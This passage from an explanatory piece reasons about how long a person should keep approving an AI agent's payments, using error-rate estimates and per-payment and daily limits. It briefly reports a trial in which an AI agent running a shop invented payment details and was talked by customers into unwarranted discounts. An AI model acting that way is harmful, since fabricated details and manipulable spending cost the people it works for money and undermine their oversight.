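This assumes she knows the agent's error rate. If she starts with no idea of it, she can estimate it as 1/(n + 2) after n successes in a row, as with the aid in the virtual-reality experiment. Approving irreversible £2,000 payments is worthwhile until the error rate falls to one in 1,800, which would take 1,798 correct payments in a row. For drafts, she can stop approving outlines after two good ones.

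The agent's good drafts are weak evidence that it will make payments accurately, but Biswas and colleagues' results suggest that she will rely on them anyway. If the agent got 10 per cent of payments wrong, but its fluent messages led her to believe the figure was 2 per cent, she would underestimate the average loss by £160 a payment.

A long run of successes is also weak evidence of how an agent will handle situations that have not yet arisen. Wheeler and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent ran a small shop for a month. The agent invented payment details, and customers easily talked it into discounts it should not have given. Someone who finds a way to fool the owner's agent can repeat the trick, so its mistakes may come in a burst rather than once in every hundred payments. A limit of £111 on each payment would protect her poorly, because 50 false bills for £100 each would cost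 her £5,000. She also needs a limit on what the agent can spend in a day without her approval.
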